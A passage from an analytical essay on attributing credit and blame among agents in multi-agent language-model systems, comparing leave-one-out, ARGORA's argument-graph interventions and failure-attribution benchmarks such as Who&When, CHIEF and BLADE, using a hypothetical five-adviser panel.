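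Leave-one-out identified the key agents as well as methods that try many groups, with between about a half and a twelfth of the computation. I would expect that for bottlenecks, since a bottleneck is an agent with no backup. When harm is overdetermined, however, the agents do back each other up, so leave-one-out gives all five advisers on the unanimous majority panel 0. One of the designs that Lu and colleagues tested could have the same problem. Its agents work separately and the system returns the first successful attempt, so if two agents would have succeeded, removing either one doesn't affect whether the system succeeds.

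An agent can deserve credit for one outcome and blame for another in the same discussion. In a team that made medical diagnoses, for example, some agents improved accuracy but lowered the team's score for ethical behaviour. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition likewise assesses agents separately for each outcome.

### Turning a discussion into a causal model

Deleting an agent removes everything it said, whereas *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) works with individual arguments. Several language models each propose an answer and then add arguments that support or attack what has already been said. A coordinating model gives every argument a starting score between 0 and 1. The program arranges the arguments in a tree under each proposed answer and calculates each argument's strength from its starting score and the strengths of the arguments directly below it. The answer with the highest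 calculated strength is selected.

These calculations are structural equations, so ARGORA can intervene on them. For each argument in turn, it cuts the link to the point the argument supports or attacks, recalculates, and records how much the strength of the answer changes. It then reports the most influential argument.

Repeated arguments cause a problem here, as Jin and colleagues recognise. Under ARGORA's default formula, supporting arguments combine like independent chances of success. Suppose an answer has a starting score of 0.5 and one supporting argument of strength 0.8. Its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and removing the argument lowers it by 0.4. With five such arguments, the final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁵) = 0.9998, and removing one lowers it by only 0.0006, so five advisers who make the same good point would each appear to have contributed almost nothing.

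ARGORA deals with this by dropping arguments that are too similar to ones already in the tree. If only one of the five copies remains, its influence returns to 0.4. This is sensible for finding out which reason determined the decision, but it can't show how responsible each adviser was, because the filter has removed four advisers' arguments, and which one remains may depend on small differences in wording. Five different arguments for the same conclusion would pass the filter and still mask one another's influence, because ARGORA's explanations cut only one link at a time. Jin and colleagues leave richer interventions to future work.

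The ARGORA experiments used three experts, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and seven sets of questions. With its default formula and final correction step, ARGORA beat every baseline, including a majority vote of three separate answers, on four sets. It tied for first on one set and came slightly behind on two. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it scored 88%, while the best baseline scored 83%.

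These results show that the method can reach good answers, but they don't test its causal explanations. Within the program, the explanations are exact, because the program chooses the winner with those equations. But a human who reads five arguments doesn't follow a known formula, so applying ARGORA to the panel would explain precisely how the arguments affected ARGORA's score, but might not explain well how they affected the human.

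### The search for one decisive step

Engineers who debug multi-agent systems usually start from a log of a failed run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the standard dataset for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure. It has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours annotating them, and each was unsure about 15–30% of their own annotations.

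The experts looked for the earliest "decisive error", a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The best automatic methods in the 2025 paper identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time.

Accuracy has improved since then. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which rebuilds the log as a graph of subtasks, agents and steps before looking for the source of the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how a mistake spreads and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received, to separate the agent that introduced an error from those that passed it on. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated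 Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the simpler method of asking recent models to find the error.

| Method | Agent / step, hand-built system | Agent / step, automatically generated systems |
|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 77.6% / 29.3% | 76.8% / 52.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1% / 32.8% | 66.7% / 50.0% |
| BLADE | 58.6% / 31.0% | 66.7% / 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8, asked directly | 78.6% / 39.3% | 61.9% / 46.0% |
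| Opus 5, asked directly | 82.1% / 35.7% | 66.7% / 50.8% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Liao and colleagues list lower figures for CHIEF than its inventors do, except for the 29.3%. The percentages for the Opus models are consistent with a test set of only 28 hand-built runs, so one run would change them by almost four points. Still, asking a recent model directly does about as well as using elaborate methods built on older models, and all of these approaches fail to identify the right step in about half of the runs or more.

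Some of the missing accuracy may be recoverable. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of seven small models and found that the classifiers identified the faulty step much more often than the models' own answers did. For one model with seven billion parameters, the classifier was right 48% of the time on the automatically generated systems, compared with 14% for the best of three ways of asking the model.

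Better methods won't help with a run that has no single decisive step. Suppose the five advisers speak in turn under the majority rule and all argue for the harmful action. Whom the search blames depends on what the method assumes about the later steps:

- If the others argue as they actually did, there is no decisive error.
- Zhang and colleagues' definition adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". Correcting adviser 1 then corrects everyone, and since the earliest decisive error counts, adviser 1 gets all the blame.
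- Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, test a step by correcting it together with everything before it. The outcome changes when the correction reaches adviser 3, so this test points to adviser 3.

All five advisers did the same thing in every case. For joint errors, *DCFA* blames the step whose correction reduces the failure most. This can work when an answer can be partly right, but on the panel the human either acts or doesn't, so all five advisers tie.

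A different problem arises under q = 5, where each adviser's argument is decisive. Choosing the earliest one blames adviser 1 and clears four others who could equally have stopped the harm. *ReCast* (2026) describes the root cause as "unique by definition". The earliest decisive error is unique when there is one, but choosing it is a convention for labelling data and doesn't show that the first adviser was more responsible than the last.

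*BLADE* reached 80.9% step accuracy on one set of runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers insert the errors. It reached 56.6% on runs from a debate system, the test case closest to the panel. Inserting errors at known locations makes accuracy easier to check, but tests built this way reveal little about harms that several agents bring about independently.

Checking an answer with more models also has limits. In the method from *Who Broke the System?*, several evaluators review a judge's guess, and their votes are weighted by their confidence. But each evaluator sees the guess before giving its own view. If the evaluators tend to follow the judge, their agreement adds little evidence that the guess is right.

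*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that each failure has one cause. For each of the 289 logs collected, three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to the failure. They disagreed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of what a good run would have looked like. The paper keeps all the marked steps and ranks them by how many experts chose each one. It argues that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at attributing failures than they are, by counting reasonable answers as wrong when they didn't match the single label.

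This format suits the panel much better, since the experts could mark all five arguments. But it measures agreement between experts rather than responsibility. All three experts might mark every argument both when q = 1 and when q = 5, which would produce identical rankings, even though an engineer would have to change five advisers in the first case and only one in the second.

A search based on Chockler and Halpern's measure would look for the smallest set of corrections that averts the harm, which contains three corrections on the majority panel. The number of sets to test depends on whether each correction applies to an agent or to a single step. Five advisers form 31 groups, and Lu and colleagues ran every group in their comparison of real and imagined removals. The hand-built logs in Who&When have up to 130 steps, which gives 8,385 pairs and 357,760 sets of three. It therefore makes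 sense to find the responsible groups of agents first and then examine the individual steps within them.

Whoever runs this search must also be able to rerun the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes between systems that one organisation controls, systems in which several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organisation that runs all five advisers can replay the discussion with any group of them changed. If five companies each supply one adviser, none of them can do this alone, and they would have to agree in advance to keep their models available for such tests.
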